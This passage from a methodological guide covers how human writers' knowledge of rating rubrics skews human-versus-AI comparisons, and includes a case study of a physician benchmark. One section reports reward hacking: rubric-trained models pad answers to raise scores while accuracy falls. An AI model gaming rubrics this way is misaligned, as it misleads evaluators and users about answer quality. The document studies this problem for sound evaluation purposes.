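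Equal time is harder to arrange than equal pay, since the form takes time to read and gives writers something to check their replies against. The equal-care group could read a page of the same length about a neutral subject, such as the study's privacy rules. Researchers should also record how long each reply took. If the rubric group still spent longer, some of its lead may be due to effort. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, a review of creativity research, reports separate meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies) for time limits and instructions.

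Writers may also secretly use a chatbot, and a rubric is easy to paste into one. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran an AI-text detector on 50 conversations from each of their four groups. It flagged between 6% and 14% of the participants' texts as machine-written. If writers given the rubric used chatbots much more than writers without it, the experiment would partly be comparing a chatbot with people.

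The model answers the same openings twice, once with the plain instructions and once with the rubric in its prompt. It should generate only one reply each time. If the openings come from recorded conversations, the researchers can add the original replies. These show how the original speakers score, but those speakers weren't randomly assigned, so their scores can't help separate the causes.

Raters then score all the replies in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them or which instructions the writer had. Researchers should set the rules for excluding careless raters in advance. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* excluded raters who failed an attention check or whose agreement with others fell below a kappa of 0.2.

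### Worked numbers

Suppose raters mark whether each reply meets the rubric, and the score is the percentage of replies that meet it. These results are invented.

| Replies from | Score |
|---|---|
| People, plain prompt | 70 |
| People, equal care | 74 |
| People, rubric | 82 |
| Model, without the rubric | 80 |
| Model, with the rubric | 86 |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

effect of effort = 74 − 70 = 4

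rubric-knowledge effect = 82 − 74 = 8

model's gain from the rubric = 86 − 80 = 6

The score gap depends on which people meet which version of the model.

| Human baseline | Gap for model without the rubric | Gap for model with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (70) | +10 | +16 |
| Equal care (74) | +6 | +12 |
| Rubric (82) | −2 | +4 |

A model that hasn't seen the rating criteria scores 10 points higher than people who simply reply and 6 points higher than people who take care, but 2 points lower than people who have read the criteria.

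The model led careful people by 4 points when both had the rubric, down from 6 when neither did. The lead shrank because having the rubric raised the people's score by 8 points and the model's by 6.

With the rubric, people and the model reduced their failures by about the same proportion. The people's failures fell from 26 to 18 in every hundred replies, a drop of 31%, and the model's fell from 20 to 14, a drop of 30%. People gained more points, but the model started closer to 100 and had less room to improve, so the difference is not good evidence that people make better use of a rubric. A model may also gain little from a rubric because it learned similar criteria in training, and omitting the rubric from its prompt would not remove that knowledge.

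### Whether the replies improved

The 8 points could come from better replies or only from a closer fit to the rubric. To find out which, the researchers also need to measure overall preference, using separate raters who never see the rubric. These raters read an opening with one reply from the equal-care group and one from the rubric group, and choose the reply they would rather have received. If they favour the rubric group's replies more as the rubric score rises, the replies improved; otherwise the gain reflects only a closer fit to the rubric.

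Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, set a precedent for using separate raters. They collected summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four models, along with the human reference text for each task. One group of raters checked every text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition and false claims, and then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group gave only an overall score, using whatever standards they thought important. Nobody could be in both groups.

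Raters who had used the checklist gave overall scores that were more closely related to almost every error on it, so checking for errors had influenced their general opinion. The checklist also affected how the human text compared with the models' text.

| Overall score, 1 to 5 | Raters without the checklist | Raters with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |
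| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |

The human text came third of five when raters hadn't seen the checklist and last when they had. The paper reports it as last without making this distinction. Most of these differences are too small to mean much on their own, but if a study took both outcomes from the same raters, its design could create some of the agreement it found between them.

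Research on training models shows that judges can reach opposite verdicts with and without the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to score well on medical rubrics and had three strong models compare it with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a reply meets by including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

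Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models in four fields and had two judges compare them with the untrained model, without giving the judges a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. They also preferred it in dialogue, although one did so in only 55% of pairs. They disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. One judge is therefore not enough to measure preference, and if the judges are models, people should check their judgements.

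Human writers probably won't go to such extremes, because reading a form once is a much weaker influence than hundreds of rounds of training. The studies are useful mainly because they show that either result is possible, even with carefully written criteria.

A real improvement may look surprisingly small in the preference results. In the invented figures, knowing the rubric turns 8 more replies in every hundred into ones that meet it. Suppose that raters prefer a reply that meets the rubric whenever the other doesn't, and split evenly on the remaining pairs. The rubric group would then win

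50% + (82% − 74%) / 2 = 54%

of the comparisons. A result of 54% may therefore mean that the whole gain was real. It could be higher if the rubric also improved replies that would have met it anyway. A result near 50% suggests an artefact, and one clearly below 50% suggests that the writers made their replies worse to meet the criteria.

Raters without a rubric can also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, then checked some of the answers for factual errors themselves. They found errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers, but crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. If knowing the rubric makes writers sound more confident, raters could prefer their replies even as accuracy falls. Replies that make factual claims therefore need a separate fact-check.

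A second rubric can't replace the preference outcome, because gains on one set of criteria may not carry over to another. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, 2026) used 105 health questions that each had a rubric written by experts and others written by models. They had a model edit its answers to meet every criterion in one rubric, then scored the new answers on another. When the edits targeted model-written rubrics, the gain on the expert rubric was clearly above zero for only one of the three models that wrote them. With that model's rubrics, the edited answers met only 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had failed.

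### Testing the rubric before recruiting writers

Researchers can detect some artefacts with little effort by editing a few replies and rescoring them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 medical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the score by about 1 point. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. These figures suggest that a writer, or a model in training, would probably add such mentions when trying to score well.

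The equivalent edits for conversation would be to add a tennis player's name to "That's nice" without improving the reply, and to remove the part of a good reply that responds to the speaker's feelings. If adding the name raises the score more than the removal lowers it, the researchers should fix the rubric before paying anyone to write to it.

Researchers should also check that bad replies score poorly on the rubric. Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with deliberately poor ones, which a model had written to satisfy the criteria for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. The physicians' answers may not have been very good, or the rubrics may have missed what was good about them. In either case, a few more points on such a rubric would be weak evidence of a better answer.

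### How many replies the experiment needs

The main comparison is between 74% and 82%. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent replies needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets hold the variation expected from yes-or-no marks. With the invented scores,

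n = 7.84 × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.08² = 7.84 × 0.34 / 0.0064 = 417

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 420. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many replies. A score that averages two yes-or-no marks, such as sensible and specific, varies no more than a single mark with the same average, so 420 is still enough.

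This calculation treats each reply as independent, but one person's replies tend to be alike, just as turns in one conversation are. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between writers. If it is ρ and each person writes m replies, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten replies each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so each group needs about 610 replies. The table shows the trade-off between writers and replies at that correlation.

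| Replies per writer | Factor | Replies per group | Writers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 420 | 420 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 504 | 101 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 609 | 61 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 819 | 41 |

Ten replies per writer is a reasonable compromise, and the three groups would then need 183 writers and 1,830 replies. The writing would cost about $7,300 at $4 a reply, the rate for the freelance news summaries, but the rate could probably be lower because a line of small talk takes much less time to write than a summary. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.2, each group would need about 1,180 replies from 118 writers.

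An experiment of this size measures the effect of effort poorly. Detecting a difference between 70% and 74% with the same power takes nearly 2,000 independent replies per group, or almost 2,900 if each writer contributes ten. With 610 replies per group, the estimated effect of effort would be 4 points, give or take 6, and the estimated effect of knowing the rubric would be 8 points, give or take a little under 6.

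The preference outcome needs a large sample too. Distinguishing 54% from an even split takes about 1,220 independent comparisons. With 610, the margin of error is about 4 points either way even before allowing for repeated writers, so a result of 51% would fit both an artefact and a real improvement. A lack of statistical significance therefore isn't enough to call a gain an artefact. Researchers who want to make that claim should decide in advance how small the preference for rubric-informed replies must be, and collect enough comparisons to rule out anything larger.

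To analyse the rubric scores, the researchers can use a model that allows for differences between both writers and openings:

log-odds of meeting the rubric = a + b × care + c × rubric + writer + opening

Here "care" is 1 for the equal-care and rubric groups and 0 for the plain group, while "rubric" is 1 only for the rubric group, so b is the effect of effort and c is the effect of knowing the rubric. Without the last two terms, the invented scores give a = 0.85, b = 0.20 and c = 0.47. Their sum, 1.52, converts back to the rubric group's 82%.

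The writer term represents how well each person tends to score, so the analysis doesn't treat ten replies by one person as the work of ten people. The opening term likewise represents how well replies to each opening tend to score, since it is easier to be specific about tennis than about "How are you?" The rubric may also help more with some openings than with others. If so, the researchers can let c vary by opening, which gives a more realistic margin of error for openings the study didn't include.

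### Length

Writers who know the rubric will often write more, and raters may favour longer replies regardless of content. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. When a study compares a model with found text, length is a confounder because the two sources differ in length for reasons unrelated to the comparison, and that difference may affect the scores. Comparing only replies of similar length seems a natural way to remove this confounder.

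In the randomised experiment, this can remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure, because any extra length comes from the instructions. Suppose the 74% and 82% break down as follows.

| | Equal care: share of replies | Equal care: meet the rubric | Rubric: share of replies | Rubric: meet the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 60% | 66% | 30% | 68% |
| Long replies | 40% | 86% | 70% | 88% |
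| All replies | 100% | 74% | 100% | 82% |

Among replies of similar length, the rubric group leads by only 2 points. The other 6 points arise because the group wrote more long replies, but the table doesn't show that the extra length was padding. In the LaMDA example about throwing a ball, the better answer was longer because it explained how to do it. Adjusting for length would remove credit for that explanation as well as for any padding.

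The adjustment also undoes part of the randomisation. People in the equal-care group who wrote long replies did so unprompted and may have been unusually keen, while many ordinary writers in the rubric group wrote long replies because of the criteria. A comparison of long replies is therefore between different kinds of people, and the 2-point difference could be too low or too high.

Researchers should report the unadjusted effect first and the adjusted one as a secondary result. The preference raters can help identify padding, since they have no criterion to check and may find a padded reply tedious. Researchers can also test the effect of length directly by adding empty words to some equal-care replies and seeing whether the scores rise. They could instead give all the groups the same maximum length, but that could stop writers from using what they know.

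Shortening a reply doesn't necessarily improve it. In the medical part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on rubrics made the answers four times as long and lowered their score on a separate set of physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers by 42% left that score about the same, so length explained little of the drop.

### Evidence from classrooms and creativity tests

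Education researchers have often tested whether students do better work when they can see the rubric. Across 21 studies with control groups, students who had a rubric scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) Allowing for a moderate tendency to publish only favourable results lowers the estimate to 0.45. In 12 studies that measured students before and after, the rubric groups improved by 0.38 standard deviations more than the control groups.

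The effect varies so widely across the 21 studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.56 standard deviations to a gain of 1.70. The average also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the rubric, because all the studies had students assess their own or each other's work as well, and many added feedback or example assignments. Some did not assign students at random. Critics worry that students with a rubric learn to comply with it instead of learning the subject, which is the artefact problem in another setting. So far they have supported this mainly with anecdotes and personal experience.

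Creativity tests come closer to changing only the instructions. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load in Divergent Thinking* (Kleinkorres, Forthmann and Holling, 2021), 51 people thought of uses for everyday objects in four ten-minute tasks. The instructions asked for as many uses as possible in two tasks and for unusual uses in the other two. When asked for unusual uses, people produced fewer ideas, but the ideas were more creative and more varied. Naming a criterion therefore improved performance on it in the same amount of time. Pooled results from 31 studies of such tests suggest that adding a request for creativity to the usual request for many ideas raises performance by about 0.24 standard deviations.

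The invented gain of 8 points is similar in size. If reply quality follows a bell curve and replies above a certain point meet the rubric, raising the share that meets it from 74% to 82% takes a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations. A shift of 0.45, the corrected classroom estimate, would raise the share from 74% to about 86%. This conversion is rough because essays and lists of uses for a knife differ from conversation, but it suggests that 8 points is a sensible effect to plan for.

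### The closest published experiment on dialogue

No published dialogue study seems to have run the full design, with an equal-care group, a model with and without the rubric, and preference ratings from people who hadn't seen the rubric. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues came closest. They had 968 people each hold three text conversations with a model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. After the first conversation, they randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no help, one watched two videos about supportive communication totaling about a minute and a half, one received personal feedback from an AI coach, and one received both the videos and the feedback.

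A model scored the conversations on six kinds of behaviour, including validating the other person's feelings and giving unsolicited advice. Compared with no help, the videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and the combination by 1.26. The videos are the closest equivalent to showing writers the criteria. The coach also commented on each person's attempts, so its effect includes that of practice with feedback. The conversations didn't become noticeably longer, so people can raise a rubric score considerably without writing more.

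The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of trying harder, because no group received only a request to take more care. One result suggests that such a request might not have helped much. After their conversations, 74% of participants said they had encouraged their partner to say more, but the model rated only 18% as having done so effectively. People who think they are already doing well may not know what to change when asked to try harder.

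The preference evidence is encouraging but indirect. Another 150 people read pairs of conversations and chose the one with better empathic communication, a narrower question than which conversation they would rather have had. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by 1. The AI coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices implies about 58%. The pairs also came from the whole range of scores, so the raters weren't directly comparing coached people with uncoached ones.

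The same setup could support the full experiment with a few changes. Another group would be asked only to respond with care, and separate raters who don't know the six criteria would choose between that group's conversations and the video group's. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues also had several models play the supporter, mainly to see how similar their wording was. Running those models with and without the criteria, and scoring them alongside the people, would provide the missing gaps between human and model scores.

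## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

Few published comparisons include an experiment that measures the effect of knowing the criteria. For the others, readers have to work out from the paper what the human writers knew, and they can do so only if the researchers describe how they collected the human replies as carefully as how they rated them.

### What a paper should disclose

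With the following details, a reader can judge whether knowledge of the rubric could have changed the result.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The writers' instructions, word for word | A request for "engaging" replies or a minimum length can raise scores without naming a criterion |
| Whether writers saw the rubric, and how much of it | This decides whether the replies are plain-prompted or rubric-informed |
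| Whether any writers also rated replies or helped write the rubric | They would know the criteria even if their instructions left them out |
| Pay, and the time writers spent | A low human score may reflect little effort |
| Tools, including search engines and chatbots | People without search may lose points on facts that the model could look up |
| The length of the human and the model replies | A large difference suggests that the two sides were doing different jobs |
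| Whether raters scored single replies or whole conversations | The two can give opposite results |
| What the model was trained on and told, and how many replies it drafted | The model may have practised the criteria, or submitted the best of many attempts |

Researchers should print the writers' instructions in full, because a summary can leave out whether the writers saw the rating criteria. "Crowdworkers wrote a reply to each opening" accurately describes both Google studies, although only LaMDA's writers had the list of qualities. The instructions include anything the writers saw before they started, such as the job advertisement, a qualifying test or feedback on practice replies.

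The time people spent writing is more informative than the time limit, because someone who earns a fixed fee per reply has a reason to finish quickly even if they have all day. Median lengths for the human and model replies are enough to raise the right questions. Critics of the study of physicians on Reddit, for example, could see from the published word counts that the doctors and ChatGPT had written very different kinds of answer.

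A company that doesn't want to publish a model's training data can still disclose whether the training included ratings on the same or similar criteria, and whether the model's prompt included the rubric.

All this fits in a paragraph. The one below describes an invented study with the three groups of writers from the randomised experiment.

> Each of 183 writers answered ten small-talk openings for $2 a reply. A third of them, chosen at random, received only the opening and the line "Reply as you would if a friend sent you this message". We also asked another third to take about three minutes and revise their reply. The last third received the same request and read the raters' form. No writer rated replies or worked on the form, and we told all of them not to use search engines or chatbots. The three groups took a median of 1, 3 and 3.5 minutes per reply. Their median lengths were 9, 16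 and 21 words, compared with 24 for the model, which wrote one reply per opening. Raters scored each reply on its own. The model's developer trained it on helpfulness ratings but has not disclosed the criteria. The appendix contains all instructions.

### How often the information is missing

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, although developers often describe their models as "super-human". They turned their recommendations into a checklist for planning a baseline and writing it up.

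The most detailed figures on reporting come from Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 language technology conferences, all of which had people judge longer passages of model-written text. They recorded which of 20 details about the human evaluation each paper disclosed. The median paper disclosed 7, and none disclosed all 20.

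| Detail | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for the raters | 52% |
| Where the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| The rating screen or its code | 28% |
| Restrictions on who could take part | 14% |

Almost every paper names the qualities it measured, but only about half include the guidelines defining them for raters. Without those guidelines, a reader might know that raters scored "specificity" but not that "That's nice" counted as a failure.

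All these figures concern raters, the people who assess model output. None of Mei and colleagues' 20 criteria covers who wrote the human replies in a comparison or what those writers knew. The 52% for guidelines is the closest published figure to a rate for writers' instructions, which is probably lower. Raters produce the main result of such a paper, while the human replies are often a single bar on a chart, so authors have less reason to describe the writers in detail.

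Even 52% is generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, however thin. The sampling error is about 6 points either way. (The standard errors in the paper's appendix are much smaller, around 0.1 points. They look like the correct values divided by the square root of 500, the number of times the researchers resampled their data.)

A reader should check the appendix before deciding that a detail is missing, since 20% of the papers described their human evaluation only there.

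Conferences already ask for some of this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) found that the author checklists for ACL and NeurIPS both request the instructions and pay given to human participants. People who write reference responses are participants too, so the request should cover them. But authors fill in the checklists themselves, and Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely audit the answers.

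*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about pictures, and 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 didn't give the number of people who took the test, and only one mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter by having 120 people answer questions from ten of these tests under different viewing conditions. Online, people got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. A paper that reported only "human accuracy" could have used either score.

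In this experiment, seeing the question in advance, and so knowing what to look for, raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points when they had unlimited time but by 1.8 points when they had only a glimpse. Writers who know the rating criteria may likewise gain more when they also have time to revise. The comparison is loose, because the question is part of the task and a rubric is not.

A missing description can also make a human score impossible to reproduce. For one test of fine detail in large images, the original paper reported human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues could obtain at most 60.6%, on a sample of the same items with only two answer options. They suspect that people couldn't make out small objects on a screen of fixed size. The original participants may have had a better view, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check. Kang and colleagues note that a gap in the documentation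 isn't evidence that the original study was careless.

Developers of the most capable models usually publish their results in their own reports, outside the conference system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for those reports, and its summary checklist has three items for a human baseline:

- describe the people and how the developer recruited them
- give their scores, and describe any differences between their test and the model's
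- describe how the developer elicited their performance, meaning what it did to get people to show what they could do

Whether people saw the grading criteria belongs under the second or third item, but neither mentions it explicitly, so a developer working from the summary could overlook it. Adding a fourth item, such as "state what participants knew about the scoring", would fix this with almost no extra work. Under the standard, a report without a human baseline should explain why and give some other point of comparison.

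*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked how well three reports from spring 2025 met the standard. It found that example test items and detailed accounts of elicitation were among the weakest areas across the industry. A reader would need both to see whether a model's instructions matched those given to the people it beat.

### Checking a claim about physicians

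In April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models respond to clinicians' questions. GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on the test, and physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*).

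This is a much stronger baseline than volunteers' replies on Reddit. The physicians were writing for the study, in a field they knew, and could look things up. But neither The Decoder nor Fierce Healthcare mentions whether the physicians had seen the rubrics or knew what would earn points. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that uses the same test to rank newer models, describes the rubrics and scoring but not what the physicians knew. Readers therefore can't tell from these accounts whether the human score is plain-prompted or rubric-informed. They would need to check the instructions to the physicians in the benchmark's own paper.

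A second comparison followed in June. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians again wrote replies with unlimited time, this time with the internet but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, higher than the physician-written ones on every criterion. The table lists what the accounts of each comparison disclose.

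| Question | HealthBench Professional, April | Physician panel, June |
|---|---|---|
| Did the writers know the criteria? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Did writers also rate replies or write rubrics? | Not disclosed | A separate panel rated the replies; whether the writers had helped define the criteria is not disclosed |
| Pay | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Time | Unlimited; time taken not disclosed | Unlimited; time taken not disclosed |
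| Tools | Web access; rule on AI not disclosed | Internet, no AI |
| Reply length | Not disclosed, but the score adjusts for length | Not disclosed |
| Unit rated | One reply in a conversation | Individual replies |

The question about overlap matters more than usual here because OpenAI works with a network of more than 260 physicians who review model replies, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures. OpenAI says it turns their feedback into rubrics and also uses it to inform how ChatGPT responds. If the writers came from this network, some may have known the criteria well without seeing a form. Otherwise, their responses were compared with those of a model whose developer had spent years working on what the rubrics reward.

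The June panel also counted some failures that are easy to avoid if the writer knows about them, including not tailoring advice to local healthcare, not mentioning warning signs and not asking for missing information. A doctor who can reply only once might make a sensible assumption about the missing information instead of asking, but overlooking a warning sign is a real mistake, whatever the instructions said.

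### How large the effect would have to be

Readers who don't know whether the human writers had seen the rating criteria can still work out how much seeing them would have to raise human scores to change the result. If the writers had not seen the criteria and the model scored higher, its lead would disappear if seeing the criteria raised human scores by as much as the gap between the two scores.

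On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 in the clinical product led the physicians by

59.0 − 43.7 = 15.3 points

The same model outside that product scored 48.1, 4.4 points above the physicians. The other models in The Decoder's comparison ranged from 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 36.1 for Grok 4.2. If knowing the criteria had added 5 points to the physicians' score, they would have reached 48.7 and overtaken every model except GPT-5.4 in the clinical product. They would have needed more than 15 additional points to overtake GPT-5.4 in that product too.

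Whether a 15-point effect is plausible depends on how widely scores vary between physicians, which is not in the published accounts. It would be large compared with the 8-point effect in the invented experiment, so the clinical product's lead is fairly robust, unlike the smaller leads. If the physicians did know the criteria, their score already includes the effect and needs no correction.

The setup around a model can also affect its score. The two versions of GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points apart, and the clinical product can search millions of medical sources. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the product and how much from the way the test was built. A headline that says only "GPT-5.4" could accurately report a lead over doctors of either 4 points or 15, depending on the version.

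The test includes many questions chosen because models answer them badly, which probably lowers the models' scores more than the physicians'. About a third of the conversations came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. On an ordinary mix of questions, the models' lead might have been larger.

Showing physicians the rubric for the case they are answering would be a poor way to make the comparison fair. *InclusionMed* reports that each of the 525 cases has its own rubric, and a case-specific criterion can give away part of the answer in a way that a broad one like "specific" doesn't. If a criterion were "recommends a lower dose because of the patient's kidney disease", for example, the score of a physician who read it before replying would reflect the rubric as much as their medical knowledge.

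A better approach would be to show the physicians a few complete rubrics from other cases, with sample replies and scores. They would learn that raters reward completeness, mention of warning signs and requests for missing information, but would still have to supply the medical content themselves. A paper that uses case-specific rubrics should state which rubrics, if any, its writers saw, since "the physicians did not see the rubrics" could mean that they didn't know what raters reward, or only that they hadn't seen the rubrics for the cases they were answering.

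### When experts score poorly on experts' rubrics

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, and physicians, perhaps the same ones, earned less than half the points on them. Skalnes and colleagues similarly found that physicians' answers beat deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time on expert rubrics. A low score alone does not show that the physicians did worse than they should have or that the rubrics are bad.

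Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a common way to score a reply against a rubric:

score = points for the criteria met / total points available

In their system, a critical criterion is worth 5 points, a major one 3 and a minor one 1. Imagine a rubric with two critical, three major and six minor criteria, so that 10 + 9 + 6 = 25 points are available. A busy specialist writes a short reply that covers both critical points and one major point:

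(5 + 5 + 3) / 25 = 52%

A longer reply misses one of the critical points but covers everything else:

(5 + 9 + 6) / 25 = 80%

A patient might be safer with the first reply. HealthBench Professional may weight its criteria differently, but any score that adds up points can rank replies this way if there are enough minor criteria. Rubric writers try to list everything a good reply could contain, including points that someone writing a reply might leave out because this reader doesn't need them. The same physician might therefore write a good rubric and a good reply, and the reply could still score 52% on that rubric.

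The way researchers select criteria can also put people at a disadvantage. Tkachenko and colleagues generate rubrics automatically and test each criterion on replies from a stronger and a weaker model. They calculate

edge = share of stronger-model replies that pass − share of weaker-model replies that pass

and remove the criterion if the edge is below −0.10. Suppose the criterion is "answers the question in the first sentence", and 60% of the stronger model's replies and 75% of the weaker model's pass. The edge is −0.15, so the criterion goes. If 90% of human replies would have passed, people have just lost one of their best criteria, and nobody involved had looked at a human reply. The method is reasonable for ranking models, which is its purpose. A rubric made this way is a poor choice for comparing models with people unless someone also checks it on human replies. The rubrics in HealthBench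 Professional are physicians' work and didn't come from this system, but the same check would be useful there.

It is also possible that the physicians' replies were worse. The June panel rated them below the model's on accuracy as well as completeness, and accuracy isn't a matter of style. That comparison used different conversations and a newer model, and its raters were considering a list of qualities that OpenAI had chosen. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the physicians' low score entirely to the rubrics.

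The physicians' 43.7 is an average share of points, adjusted for length, on a set of unusually difficult conversations, so it can't mean that they gave bad advice in more than half of the cases. To find out how much the missing points matter, researchers could show specialists who haven't seen the rubric two physicians' replies to the same question, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and ask which is better. If the specialists chose the high-scoring reply only about half the time, a 15-point lead on the same rubric would be little evidence of who gives better answers.

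### Wording the claim

A claim of human-level performance should identify the people, what they knew and what they did. For HealthBench Professional, a weak version would be:

> GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors.

A corrected version would be:

On a test that overrepresents difficult conversations, GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on rubrics written by physicians. Physicians who answered in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. It is unclear whether the physicians who answered knew how raters would score their replies.

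A researcher who ran the study can do better than "unclear". In the invented experiment with three groups of writers, the model led by 10 points when neither side had the rubric and by 4 when both did. With 610 replies in each condition and ten from each writer, each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. The first gap is clearly above zero, but the second could be due to chance. The weak version of the claim ignores the difference:

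> Our chatbot has surpassed human-level conversation.

The corrected version keeps both results and drops the word "conversation", because raters saw only single replies:

> We compared the chatbot's single replies to small-talk openings with those of paid crowdworkers. When neither had seen the rubric, 80% of the chatbot's replies met it, compared with 70% of the crowdworkers'. When both had seen it, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference within the margin of error. We did not test whole conversations.

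The phrase "below human level" needs the same care when the only writers who outscored the model had studied the rating form. Even a one-sentence summary in an abstract can specify which writers the model was compared with: "Our chatbot's replies scored about as high as those of paid writers who knew the criteria, and higher than those of writers who did not."
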